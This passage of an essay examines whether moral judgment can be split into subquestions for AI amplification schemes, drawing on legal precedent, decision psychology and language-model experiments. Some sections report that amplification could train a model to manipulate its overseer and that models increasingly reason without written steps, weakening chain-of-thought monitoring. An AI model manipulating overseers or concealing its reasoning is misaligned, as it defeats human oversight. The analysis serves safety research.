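- Silence because of the promise conflicts with Ben's case, where the promise lost to a lie.
- Silence because of the shame conflicts with the teacher's case.
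- Telling because her father asked directly conflicts with Ana's case.
- Telling because of the lie conflicts with nothing, and neither does telling because the secret concerns his own child.
- Silence because of the promise and the shame together conflicts with nothing either.

The past decisions therefore rule out three reasons but neither verdict. The last line may seem surprising, because the promise has lost to the lie and the shame has lost to the father's claim. If each consideration had a fixed score and the scores added up, the lie and the claim together would outweigh the promise and the shame together. Horty's ranking compares whole sets of considerations without that assumption, so it allows the promise and the shame to be stronger in combination.

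If the root chooses telling over silence because of the lie, that decision is added to the settled cases. Anyone who later faces the same promise, lie and shame, with no further reason to stay silent, will also have to tell.

The conflict test suits a tree well because each node can compare the proposed decision with one past case without information about the others. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as building a shared ranking of reasons through a procedure that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". Horty was writing about judges, but a tree could check a thousand precedents at once by assigning each to a separate node.

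### Where the whole case comes back

A tree can divide the checking, but somebody first has to turn each story into a list of considerations. The table above records "own child" in the teacher's case and would record the same for Maya. That entry leaves out the difference between a schoolboy and a grown man, which came up as soon as a node compared the two stories.

Horty's test also requires each consideration to favour the same side in every case, which holism denies. The lie, for example, favours telling only because it cancels a promise Maya made. Horty's model also assumes that an extra consideration never weakens the side it favours, and Tucker's example of the runner breaks this condition. Suppose someone once decided not to run because of the heat, although they wanted the exercise. Under the test, they may not run for exercise on a day that is both hot and rainy, even if the rain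 makes running pleasant. Whoever draws up the list could avoid these problems by treating such facts as a single consideration, but would first have to judge how they interact.

A difference between two cases may also matter only in combination with another. Suppose again that Maya's brother means to tell their father himself after his release, and that Ana's friend means to announce her pregnancy herself. A node that compares these intentions will find no difference. A node that compares the people asking will find that Maya's father is dying, but it may reasonably answer that dying people have no special right to other people's secrets. Only someone with both facts will see that the father, unlike the colleague, won't hear the news unless Maya tells him.

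Judging whether two cases are alike is itself a holistic judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists when two cases count as similar among the subject's main philosophical problems. Räsänen and Häyry (2024), in *Fifty Years of Killing and Letting Die*, describe a further difficulty. Rachels drew a conclusion about euthanasia by comparing a man who drowns his cousin with one who lets his cousin drown. But letting the cousin drown is plainly wrong, whereas letting a patient die is sometimes permissible, so the verdict does not carry over. A perfect analogy would not help either, they argue, because people would be as divided about it as they are about euthanasia. If this is right, any case clear enough to serve as a paradigm is too different from the disputed case to settle it.

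The dilemma is probably less severe when several cases are available, since each can settle part of the question. Ben's case doesn't help us judge the father's claim, but it does settle how a lie affects a promise. The root still has to combine these partial answers.

Someone must also choose the paradigms, which is as difficult as choosing what to ask. If the node that looks for similar cases classifies Maya's problem as one about keeping secrets, it may return three cases like Ana's. The bioethicist Richard Zaner objected to Jonsen's method for a related reason. He thought a consultant who fits people's dilemmas into categories talks too much and listens too little, and should instead ask questions that help them find their own "moral voice".

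The wording of a paradigm also matters, since Hurwitz (2012) argues in *Textual Practices in Crafting Bioethics Cases* that the structure and tone of a written case influence readers' moral judgment of it. Values can also change after people settle a case. Most American doctors in the 1950s kept cancer diagnoses from their patients, so a collection from that time might have given Maya's root a clear case in favour of protecting a dying man from bad news.

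### What a tree gains from cases

Even so, comparing cases avoids one of the main problems with separate scores, because Ben's story includes the circumstances on which the weight of his promise depends. People can also take as long as they like to settle the paradigm cases in advance.

The transcript becomes easier to check because it contains specific claims that a reader can dispute. For example, someone who thinks the brother's age matters more than the root allowed can point to the line about the schoolboy, whereas a transcript that said only "his claim to know: 7" would give them no reasoning to examine.

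One experiment suggests how much splitting a comparison can help. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested language models on disputes about trade secrets, using a scheme that researchers in AI and law had developed for teaching students to argue from precedents. Each problem gave the model two cases with four considerations apiece and a chart showing how the considerations support broader legal issues. The models had to do three things:

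1. List the differences that might make the past case a poor guide to the new one. Every model scored 100 percent.
2. Take one difference and say whether a lawyer could emphasise it and whether the opponent could play it down. Scores for the reasoning models ranged from 65 to 92 percent.
3. List all the significant differences, meaning those that a lawyer could emphasise and the opponent could not play down. Scores for the reasoning models ranged from 11 to 34 percent.

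The answer to the third task follows mechanically from correct answers to the other two, so a tree could send each difference to its own node. GPT-5 scored 92 percent on single differences. If a problem has four differences and the errors are independent, separate nodes would get all four right about 72 percent of the time (0.9209⁴), while no model scored above 34 percent on the whole task. The gain would be smaller for Qwen3, the best model on the whole task, which scored 79 percent on single differences and by the same calculation would get all four right about 38 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not run such a tree, so the 72 and 38 percent figures are estimates from their scores. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones would probably do better at all three tasks.

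This is good evidence that dividing a comparison can prevent mistakes, but the result depends on precise rules for when an opponent could downplay a difference and on the ready-made lists of considerations the models received. No such rules exist for Maya's case. The need for lists may be less of an obstacle, since *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) reports that language models can identify the standard trade-secret considerations in the text of a case.

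### Collections of cases for AI

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed building collections of cases to guide AI systems, citing casuistry as one of their models. They started with legal advice, gathering 33 questions, many from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy to adopt. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed what kind of answer an AI should give, from a refusal to specific advice, and which facts this depended on. For the game company, the facts they mentioned included where it operates, whether children play its games, and what the advertisers collect.

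A language model then wrote variations on each question by changing one of these facts, such as whether the advertisers share the data they collect. Members of the public were to rate the possible answers to each variation and correct any nonsense in it. This division of labour is sensible because experts identify what matters, the model does the repetitive writing, and the people judging see the whole case.

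But the variations change one fact at a time, so they could miss the kind of interactions that worried Kagan. Three variations on each of five facts make 15 cases. Covering every combination would take 243 cases per question, or about 8,000 for all 33 questions, which is a lot for people to judge but not impossible.

Caputo (2024) noted that researchers had not yet used the approach to train a model. Jin, Wu and colleagues have since done something similar in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), training two small open models to reason about whether to comply with a request. Some versions learned from reasoning based on a long list of safety rules, and others from reasoning based on example cases and a very short rule about respecting social norms and the law. One motive was that rules handle context badly. A model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks might refuse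 to help a teacher who wants students to attack the teacher's own practice website.

The versions that learned from cases were safer and more helpful. When attackers disguised the purpose of a harmful request, they succeeded against one model 31 percent of the time after training on cases and 40 percent after training on rules. Against the other model, they succeeded 12 and 15 percent of the time. A different attack succeeded against the first model about 80 percent of the time with either kind of training. The experiment is encouraging for casuistry, but it tested whether models refuse dangerous requests, and whether to refuse is usually much clearer than whether Maya should tell her father.

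Large collections also contain contradictory decisions if many people judge the cases, and Horty's test assumes there are none. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which the past cases require a court to decide a new case for both the plaintiff and the defendant. Courts can often settle such a conflict by following the higher court or the later decision. A collection of the public's moral judgments has no higher court, so someone has to reread the conflicting cases in full and decide which ones people judged wrongly.

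## What have experiments found about judging in parts and judging whole?

Psychologists were comparing judging in parts with judging whole long before anyone proposed a tree of subquestions. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which experts predicted outcomes such as how well graduate students would do, and concluded that simple formulas predicted better than the experts. Later researchers studied when it helps to break an estimate into parts, how people's opinions of separate arguments change as they approach a verdict, and whether language models reason better in steps. Few of these experiments were about ethics, so how they apply to a case like Maya's depends on what each one measured.

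### Formulas against experts

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives an example from the psychology department at the University of Oregon. Members of the admissions committee had given applicants an overall rating, and some years later the faculty rated how well the students had done. The two ratings had a correlation of only .19, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Dawes then took each student's test score, undergraduate grades and a measure of how selective their college was, put the three on a common scale, and added them with equal weights. This sum had a correlation of .48 with the faculty's ratings. He could calculate the committee's figure for only 23 of the 111 students, but four other studies gave the same pattern:

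| What people judged | Average judge | Formula copying the judge | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .34 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .60 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .97 |

To copy a judge, researchers estimate from the judge's ratings how much weight the judge gives each feature, then apply those weights the same way every time. The copies did better than the judges in all five studies. Weights chosen at random did about as well as the copied ones, as long as each feature counted in the right direction, so consistency alone may not explain why the copies did better.

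The exact weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same features tend to rank cases similarly. Suppose X and Y are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Then X + 2Y and 2X + Y each have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4, so their correlation is 4/5 = .80. Slight differences in the scales that nodes use to score considerations may therefore do little harm over many cases. They can still do harm in a single case where the considerations are closely matched, and people are most likely to consult a tree about such cases.

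Dawes thinks that people are good at choosing which features to look at and at scoring each one, but bad at combining the scores. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors scored features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula that combined the doctors' own scores did.

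This is awkward for amplification, because the root's job is to combine the parts. Alpha Architect's *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* (2013) summarises a study with similar results, in which people rated their own jobs. Overall ratings did as well as ratings built entirely from parts. The worst method was to rate the parts first and then give an overall judgment, which is the order Maya's root follows.

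One remedy is to have a formula combine the answers at the root. But Dawes says that sums work well when each feature counts in the same direction whatever the other features are, so that a higher test score, for example, never counts against an applicant. This is close to the independence condition that Maya's promise fails, and holists deny that moral considerations meet it in general. A tree could avoid this problem by giving every node the whole story, asking how much its consideration weighs in this case, and adding the results. People would then do the scoring and a formula the combining, as Dawes recommends, but somebody would need to prevent double counting.

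Dawes's evidence also comes from cases where the outcome could be measured. Researchers could find out how long patients lived and which students got good grades, but they have no comparable way to check whether Maya should have told her father. Dawes did recommend sums for some decisions whose outcomes nobody can measure, such as choosing students for their long-term promise, if people know which features matter and in which direction. He had no direct evidence that sums do better there, and Ross would deny that the comparison holds for ethics, because he thought a sound verdict comes from perceiving the whole act.

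### Choosing a police bullet

Dawes gives one example with an obvious moral side, a 1974 dispute in Denver. The police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they thought more likely to stop someone from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that these bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side recruited ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets.

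Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman divided the question differently. They asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and the answers amounted to stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and not harming bystanders. Ballistics experts then scored each bullet on these three points without saying how much each mattered. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet with the highest total was more likely to stop an attacker than the one in use and less likely to cause injury. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

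This is good evidence that separating facts from values can settle a public dispute. It is weaker evidence that people can add up values, because the chosen bullet was better than the old one on both counts, so nobody had to give up one aim for another. Dawes adds that all but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on both counts, so any set of weights would have led to one of those eight. In Maya's case, both options her root considered have serious drawbacks. Persuading her brother to tell their father himself might be better on every count, like the Denver bullet, but a formula can select that option only if somebody has listed it.

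### Agreement between judges

Separate scores also seem to make judges agree more. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, had people rate conference talks with either one overall score or a score on each of five criteria. Raters who gave separate scores agreed more in four of the six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of those. They also agreed more about posters, though that difference could have been due to chance.

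In a tree of moral subquestions, agreement among copies of one person is only weak evidence that they are right. Scoring each criterion separately limits judges to the criteria on the form, which helps if the form is complete.

Even so, people seem to dislike scoring in parts. Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) ran three studies of colleges and job applicants, reported in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*. Participants preferred to give overall ratings, although the sums of their separate ratings followed the facts about each college more closely. The sums also matched participants' choices between pairs of colleges better than the overall ratings did, at least when they rated 10 colleges rather than 60. The researchers wanted to test whether people like overall ratings because they make it easier to slip in appealing but illegitimate criteria.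 An overall judgment of Maya's case would similarly leave room for a node's dislike of criminals, but also for a legitimate consideration that nobody had listed.

### How a sum can fit well and still be wrong

The ellipses in Dawes's table deserve a closer look. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value based on its size, its eccentricity and how grey it was. If i, j and k stand for the three features, the value was

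ij + jk + ik

Every term in this formula is an interaction, so no feature adds anything by itself. A simple sum of the three features still correlated .97 with the true values, compared with .84 for the judgments of people who received feedback after every trial. The sum did well because a higher score on any feature never lowered the value.

So an additive formula can predict people's moral verdicts well even when the considerations interact. Suppose that half the cases in a survey involve a promise, that one in twenty involves a lie by the person who wants the secret kept, and that the two are unrelated. Suppose also that people give 5 points for silence when there is a promise and no lie, and 0 in every other case.

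The best additive formula explains about 95 percent of the variation in these verdicts, which most researchers would consider an excellent fit. But it scores a promise obtained by a lie at about 2.4 points and a lie without a promise at about −2.4 points, when both should score 0. The formula fits well overall because the cases it gets wrong, such as Maya's, are rare. To find out how far moral considerations interact, researchers have to include many unusual combinations and look at the errors in those cases separately.

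### Estimating a number in parts

Splitting a question into parts can help most when a person has almost no idea of the answer. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 people a question either whole or split into parts. Splitting made answers more accurate, especially on subjects people knew little about. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, used 280 people and 10 quantities to test when this holds. Some people estimated the quantity directly, while others estimated several components, chosen so that multiplying them would give the answer.

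MacGregor and Armstrong measured each estimate's error as a ratio. A ratio of 2 means the estimate was double or half the true figure.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US each year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world each year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
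| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US each year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Splitting the question into parts gave better estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, though two of those gains could have been chance. It gave worse estimates for three of the four small quantities, but only the result for Argentine immigrants was clearly more than chance. In that case people disagreed as widely about the components as about the total, so they replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones and multiplied the errors.

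MacGregor and Armstrong give two conditions that help explain when splitting works. People should be able to estimate the parts more accurately than the whole, and their errors on the parts should not all be in the same direction. If two parts are each estimated 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

Maya's question may fail the first condition, because many people who hear her story will have a view about whether she should tell, but may be less sure how strongly a promise to a brother binds in general. A question about how to spend $100,000 for the greatest social good is more like the question about car accidents. Few people have any feel for the total effect of a health programme, but they can estimate how many people it reaches and how much it helps each one. Any tree made of copies of one person may fail the second condition, because the copies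 will tend to err in the same direction. The researchers also gave their participants a rule that was certain to turn correct parts into a correct whole, and a moral tree has no such rule.

### When the verdict changes the weights

A tree's transcript is supposed to show how the weight of each consideration led to the verdict. An experiment on legal judgment suggests that when one person judges both the considerations and the whole case, the emerging verdict also affects how much weight they give each consideration. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to judge an invented libel case. A software company, Quest, had collapsed soon after a shareholder, Smith, posted a gloomy message about it on an internet bulletin board. The two sides disagreed on six points, including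 whether Smith was vindictive and whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which could be sued for libel, or a telephone system, which could not.

Before the students heard about Quest, they rated how far they agreed with similar claims about unrelated people and companies. Then they read the case, gave a verdict, and rated the arguments again. Holyoak and Simon's main analysis covers 48 students. They separately analyzed another six, who had changed sides after giving a preliminary opinion. Of the 48, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, so the case was close. Yet three quarters of the students rated their confidence at one of the top two of five levels.

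Students' ratings of the separate arguments shifted to fit the verdict they were reaching. Those who decided for one side came to think better of all its arguments, even though the arguments had little to do with one another. They also misremembered their earlier ratings as closer to their final ones. Simon et al. (2004) recount that new information about one point in the case also changed people's opinions on the other points, including unrelated ones.

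A holist, who thinks a consideration's weight should depend on the rest of the case, might defend some of these shifts but not all of them. The two groups of students had read the same case and their weights moved in opposite directions, so the context cannot justify both movements. There is also no good reason for Smith's motives to affect judgments of whether the internet resembles a telephone. The result also weakens Tucker's point that people can judge an act first and work out the weights afterwards, because the verdict may partly shape the weights they then report.

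Splitting the work could prevent this. A node that considers only whether the father has a claim to know, and isn't told which way the case is going, cannot adjust its answer to suit the verdict. But holism calls for giving each node the whole story, which would let it form its own verdict and score its consideration to match. As a compromise, designers could send each node only the facts that affect the weight of its consideration, but someone would have to choose those facts. This is an inference from the experiment, which did not involve divided work.

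Judging an invented libel case as a student is also very different from Maya's decision about her father. But of the psychological experiments discussed here, this one is closest to her problem, because the students had to reach a verdict on conflicting arguments with no correct answer to guide them.

### Toy tasks and trees of people

The original experiments on iterated amplification used puzzles that a program could split perfectly. In one, a table assigns −1, 0 or 1 to each of the 64 possible strings of six zeros and ones. The task is to add up the entries for all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star can be either digit. Sixteen strings match this one. The total is the sum for 00\*1\*\* plus the sum for 01\*1\*\*, and each of those splits again, until only single entries remain.

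The model learned such tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers. The directly trained model needed tens of millions of correct answers, far more than the examples the splitting program supplied. Christiano and colleagues took this as evidence that training can work when the only guide is a way of splitting questions. They also wrote that the experiments do not "shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The puzzles provide even less evidence about moral questions, because arithmetic guarantees that the parts add up to the whole.

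Ought's experiments with people used more realistic tasks but had less success. In Relay, for example, volunteers solved only a tenth of the programming puzzles they started. None of these experiments tested moral judgment.

Ought explained in its 2018 talk that when a tree of workers fails at a task, people working for a few minutes at a time could not come up with the right program. The tree itself can carry out any algorithm, since each worker can perform one step of a program and pass on the result. For a moral question, a failure would mean that the workers could not find the right questions and the right way to combine the answers.

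Ought also tried to train models to predict the answers people give after thinking slowly about a question. This matters for amplification because H′ has to predict what H would decide. At the time of the talk, Ought had found it hard to make useful predictions on its data. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about what H′ could do now.

### Checking an answer piece by piece

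The calculation from the trade-secret test suggested that splitting would help a model list the significant differences between two cases. A more recent experiment shows that the benefit can depend on what is split. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked language models to decide whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. Correct answers that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported.

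Zhang compared four sets of instructions:

- break the answer into separate claims and check each against the reference
- judge the answer as a whole, looking at correctness, completeness and other listed qualities
- break the reference into separate claims and check whether the answer covers each one
- break up both

One set contained 200 questions that could each be read in several ways, so a full answer had several parts. For each question, the models judged a complete answer and one that covered only half of the parts. Checking an answer's claims one by one scored lowest, 7 to 16 percentage points below judging the answer as a whole. With this method, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16 percent of the incomplete answers as incomplete, because each claim in them was true and therefore passed.

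Breaking up the reference worked best. Its accuracy was 87 to 98 percent across three models, 12 to 21 points higher than judging as a whole, and it used about 28 percent more text. Breaking up both used far more text and did worse than breaking up the reference alone.

When the wrong answers were common misconceptions, however, checking an answer's claims was at least as accurate as judging it as a whole, because the mistake was in something the answer stated. The result also depended on how complete an answer was required to be. On 60 cases, judging as a whole was more accurate under the original labels, but checking claims was more accurate after Zhang relabelled the cases by hand using a looser standard.

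Maya's transcript resembles the incomplete answers. An auditor who checks each of her five replies only against its own question will pass them all and miss the brother's lie. Zhang's result suggests splitting up her story instead and asking, for each sentence, whether the reasoning takes it into account. One node would get the sentence about the doctors and find nothing in the transcript that deals with it. This check would take little work and would catch facts that the root had dismissed as background.

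It would miss ideas that aren't in the story, such as ringing her brother, because no sentence would lead a node to them. Many facts in a story also don't matter, so a node that flagged every unused sentence would send the root many trivial complaints. Zhang's models had an easier task because everything in the reference counted by construction. Each model also did all its checking in a single response, so the experiment tested what to split but did not compare one judge with several isolated ones.

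### Step-by-step reasoning about moral cases

Researchers have tested whether language models answer moral questions better when they work through them in parts. Zhijing Jin and colleagues made an early attempt in 2022 with MoralCoT, as part of a study of when people think it is acceptable to break a moral rule. MoralCoT led a model through the same structure for every case.

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) made a broader comparison, with 12 open models and four collections of moral cases. Asking a model to reason before answering raised its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over asking for the answer alone. Telling it to use a particular list of values together with care ethics raised accuracy by nearly the same amount, 3.7 points. Telling it to reason from first principles gave the largest gain, 7.3 points.

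In all these conditions, a single model saw the whole case. The gains show that spelling out considerations helps, but they don't show whether the work could be divided among separate nodes.

An experiment by Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, bears more directly on dividing a moral judgment into parts. They gave six OpenAI models 100 moral scenarios. The models either answered freely or worked through four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, look at it from several perspectives, and combine the analysis into a judgment. They were also either free to use any ethical theory or limited to one of five, such as Kantian ethics or utilitarianism.

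| | Any theory | One theory only |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Working in steps raised accuracy by 7 points when the models could mix moral theories, and did not raise it when they could not. This is a warning against building a moral tree by giving one node the Kantian view and another the utilitarian view. However, the single-theory figures are averages over five separate attempts, and Huang and colleagues did not pass those attempts to a root that could combine them. The experiment therefore shows that a single theory is a poor guide to the whole case, but not that a tree of specialists would fail. Models that were free to mix theories usually did. In three models that the researchers studied more closely, the leading theory changed in more than half of the moves from one step to the next.

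Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, took up Dancy's point that the right considerations vary from case to case. For each case, they had a model pick the most relevant items from 37 options, including ethical theories, values and ways of handling conflict, and then reason from those items.

Choosing considerations case by case did not reliably help on its own. Averaged over three tests, scores rose by 0.8 points for one model and fell by 0.5 and 3.5 points for two others. One case that shows why concerned a fire chief who had let his crew take home wood from public trees. The model was asked whether a person who valued both ethical public service and forgiveness would approve of punishing him. It picked ten considerations but used only two, both in favour of punishment, and answered yes. It had neglected forgiveness, and the correct answer was that the case was ambiguous.

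Lee and colleagues then trained each model on examples of its own reasoning that had led to correct answers. After this training, all three did better than they had without the method, by 4.2, 3.0 and 0.6 points. These results suggest that small models, at least, had trouble mainly with using the considerations, which fits Dawes's view that people are better at picking out features than at combining them. The models had about 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, and larger models might not need this training.

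### What counts as a correct answer?

Every percentage in these experiments depends on someone's idea of the right answer. In most of the collections, the right answers are people's judgments of the cases, so accuracy means agreement with those people. If the judgments came from 1950s doctors deciding whether to tell patients they had cancer, for example, honesty would have counted as a mistake. If a tree of subquestions brought out something most people miss, and its answer differed from theirs as a result, it would be marked wrong.

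The cases Lee and colleagues used avoid part of this problem. Each describes a person and their priorities, and the model has to say what that person would conclude. These answers are easier to check, but the description already specifies which values matter, which is much of what Maya wants to know in her case.

*MoReBench* avoids the problem in another way, by scoring the reasoning against its experts' criteria and not just the verdict. Huang and colleagues report that larger models do not reliably reason better about morality and that models tend to favour particular moral theories. Scoring the reasoning suits amplification better, because amplification depends on the quality of each step. But a model can score well by mentioning everything on the experts' list and still weigh it badly.

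### Dilemmas inside a model

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines the internals of language models, mainly two small open ones, for evidence on whether they represent a dilemma as a combination of its parts. A language model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, here 2,048, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. For each of six moral concerns, such as care or loyalty, Reblitz-Richardson trained simple classifiers to find the direction in this space that separates sentences about the concern from similar neutral sentences.

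He then tested whether the model represents a dilemma between two concerns as a mixture of the two. For each of the 15 pairs of concerns, he used 20 short dilemmas. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. Another classifier found the direction that separates these dilemmas from neutral sentences.

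If a dilemma were just a mixture of its two concerns, its direction would lie in the plane defined by their two directions. On a scale from 0 (entirely outside that plane) to 1 (entirely within it), the dilemmas averaged 0.118. When Reblitz-Richardson compared each dilemma with the planes of pairs of concerns that it did not involve, the average was 0.044. So the dilemmas share something with their own two concerns, but on average about 88 percent of a dilemma's direction lies outside that plane.

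Reblitz-Richardson takes the rest to be specific to the conflict and concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself". This would fit Moore's idea that a whole can have something its parts lack, but there are more ordinary explanations. Each dilemma classifier learned from only about 16 pairs of sentences in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so its direction is a rough estimate and would fall partly outside the plane even if the true direction lay inside it. The dilemmas differ from the single-concern sentences in wording and subject, which would also move the direction out of the plane.

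The classifiers also measure whether a text is about a conflict, not what the model thinks anyone should do. A model could represent a dilemma in its own distinct way and still reach its verdict by adding up considerations, or it could represent the dilemma as a mixture and reach a verdict that no sum could match. A more direct test would give a model all eight cases made by including or leaving out Maya's first promise, her brother's lie and her second promise, and check whether its verdicts on the simpler cases predict its verdicts on the others.

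## Do amplification schemes need moral judgment to be decomposable?

Even if such a test showed that no combination of simpler verdicts predicts the right verdict on Maya's case, advocates of amplification would not have to give up, because some deny that their schemes need moral judgment to break neatly into subquestions. Their replies are better than critics sometimes admit, but most face the same difficulty because there is no list of correct answers to moral questions to check against.

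### Small gains, many times over

Christiano and colleagues require only that the subanswers help "at all". Small gains can add up over many rounds. If each round of training made X 10 percent better, 25 rounds would make it more than ten times as good (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8). On this view, a clumsy split of Maya's question is good enough if the tree's answer is slightly better than X's immediate answer.

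This works for the puzzles in their experiments, which have correct answers. Even there, training moved on to harder puzzles whenever X matched at least 85 percent of the answers in its training data, which the splitting program and copies of X had produced. Passing that check shows that X copies the tree well. The researchers tested whether the tree was worth copying by comparing X's answers with the correct ones. With moral questions, they could still run the first check, but they would have no known correct answers to compare with X's.

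Christiano and colleagues write that if there were an outside standard, a person would not need to propose a way of splitting the question, because an AI could search for whatever gave the best answers. Without one, the way the question is split defines the task. For a moral question, then, a subanswer helps when it leads H to an answer that H thinks is better. Suppose a new subquestion about the brother's shame changes the root's verdict from telling to silence. H may be pleased that the tree is more thorough, but nothing in the training loop shows whether the verdict has improved. If half the rounds make X 10 percent better and half make it 10 percent worse, 50 rounds will leave it at about 78 percent of its original level (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78).

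*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique from 2018, similarly describes the process as a random walk through possible minds, in which imperfect local criteria define each step. It also explains how the walk could drift toward manipulation. H might run several copies of X on a question and stop as soon as one gives an answer H likes. X would then learn to produce answers that H accepts quickly, and after a few more rounds it might be very good at manipulating H, although nobody intended this.

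Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI safety, made a related point in 2018 with an imaginary program that plays Go better the longer it runs. Someone trains a copy to jump straight to the state the program reaches after 100 steps, lets the copy run for 200 more steps, and repeats this. If running longer stops improving the program's play, the copies will stop improving too, and no one will be able to tell without a record of wins and losses. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification can only bring out an ability that the original would show if it could run indefinitely. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't see this as a strong objection because he expected people to eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time.

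For moral questions, the settled cases that casuists use can partly substitute for a record of wins. If a tree began to say that Ben must keep his workmate's secret after learning of her lie, researchers would know that it was getting worse. They could test the tree on thousands of such cases after every round of training and stop if the score fell, which would catch a serious decline. But the tree could keep a perfect score on the clear cases while its answers drifted on the hard ones, which are the cases people want it for.

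The assumption that subanswers can't do harm is also doubtful. In the study of job ratings, people's overall judgments were worse when they had rated the parts first.

### The tree disappears after training

Once trained, X no longer uses the tree and may judge each case as a whole. Christiano and colleagues think this flexibility matters, because splitting an interesting problem and solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than considering the whole problem at once. A holist and an advocate of amplification could therefore agree about how a good judge thinks and disagree only about whether a tree can train such a judge.

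X might even become a better judge than the tree, just as the formulas that Dawes described did better than the judges they copied. Suppose someone has obtained a promise by lying, and 60 percent of trees include a subquestion about how the promise was obtained and reach the right verdict, while the other 40 percent leave it out and get the verdict wrong. If X learns to give the most common answer, it will be right every time. But if only 40 percent of trees include the subquestion, X will be wrong every time. Training therefore removes mistakes that trees make occasionally but entrenches those they usually make. Holists mostly predict the second kind, since a node without the story will nearly always give the standard answer about promises.

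A judgment that X makes as a whole is also harder to inspect, because the tree's transcript doesn't show how X reached it. People can still read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

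One of those properties is that models used to need written steps for hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take the same student about 6 minutes. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, and that some design changes also improve this reasoning. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. These results don't concern moral questions, but a model that can do this much mathematics without writing it down could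 probably weigh a promise against a father's claim the same way.

Christiano's plan includes a remedy, described in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. X would also learn to answer questions about why it acted as it did, in as much detail as its overseers wanted, and the overseers would thoroughly audit a random sample of its actions. The FAQ says that getting understandable descriptions of whatever thinking a system does is a major open problem, and that there is no guarantee the descriptions would be accurate.

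Auditing a moral judgment would be harder still. Auditors can often spot false accounts because the figures don't add up, but a false account of why Maya should tell her father can be consistent. If McDowell is right that wise people can't fully state what they see, an X that judged well and described itself honestly might also fail an audit that a more fluent but less honest X would pass.

### Could a tree imitate one person's reflection?

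In 2016, Christiano described a version of amplification that resembles strong HCH, but whose nodes can also run programs. Such a tree can carry out any procedure that someone can write down. Suppose Maya would reach a sound verdict on a moral question after a year's reflection, and a computer could in principle simulate her thinking. The tree could then reach the same verdict by dividing that simulation into small steps for its nodes, without breaking the moral question into subquestions.

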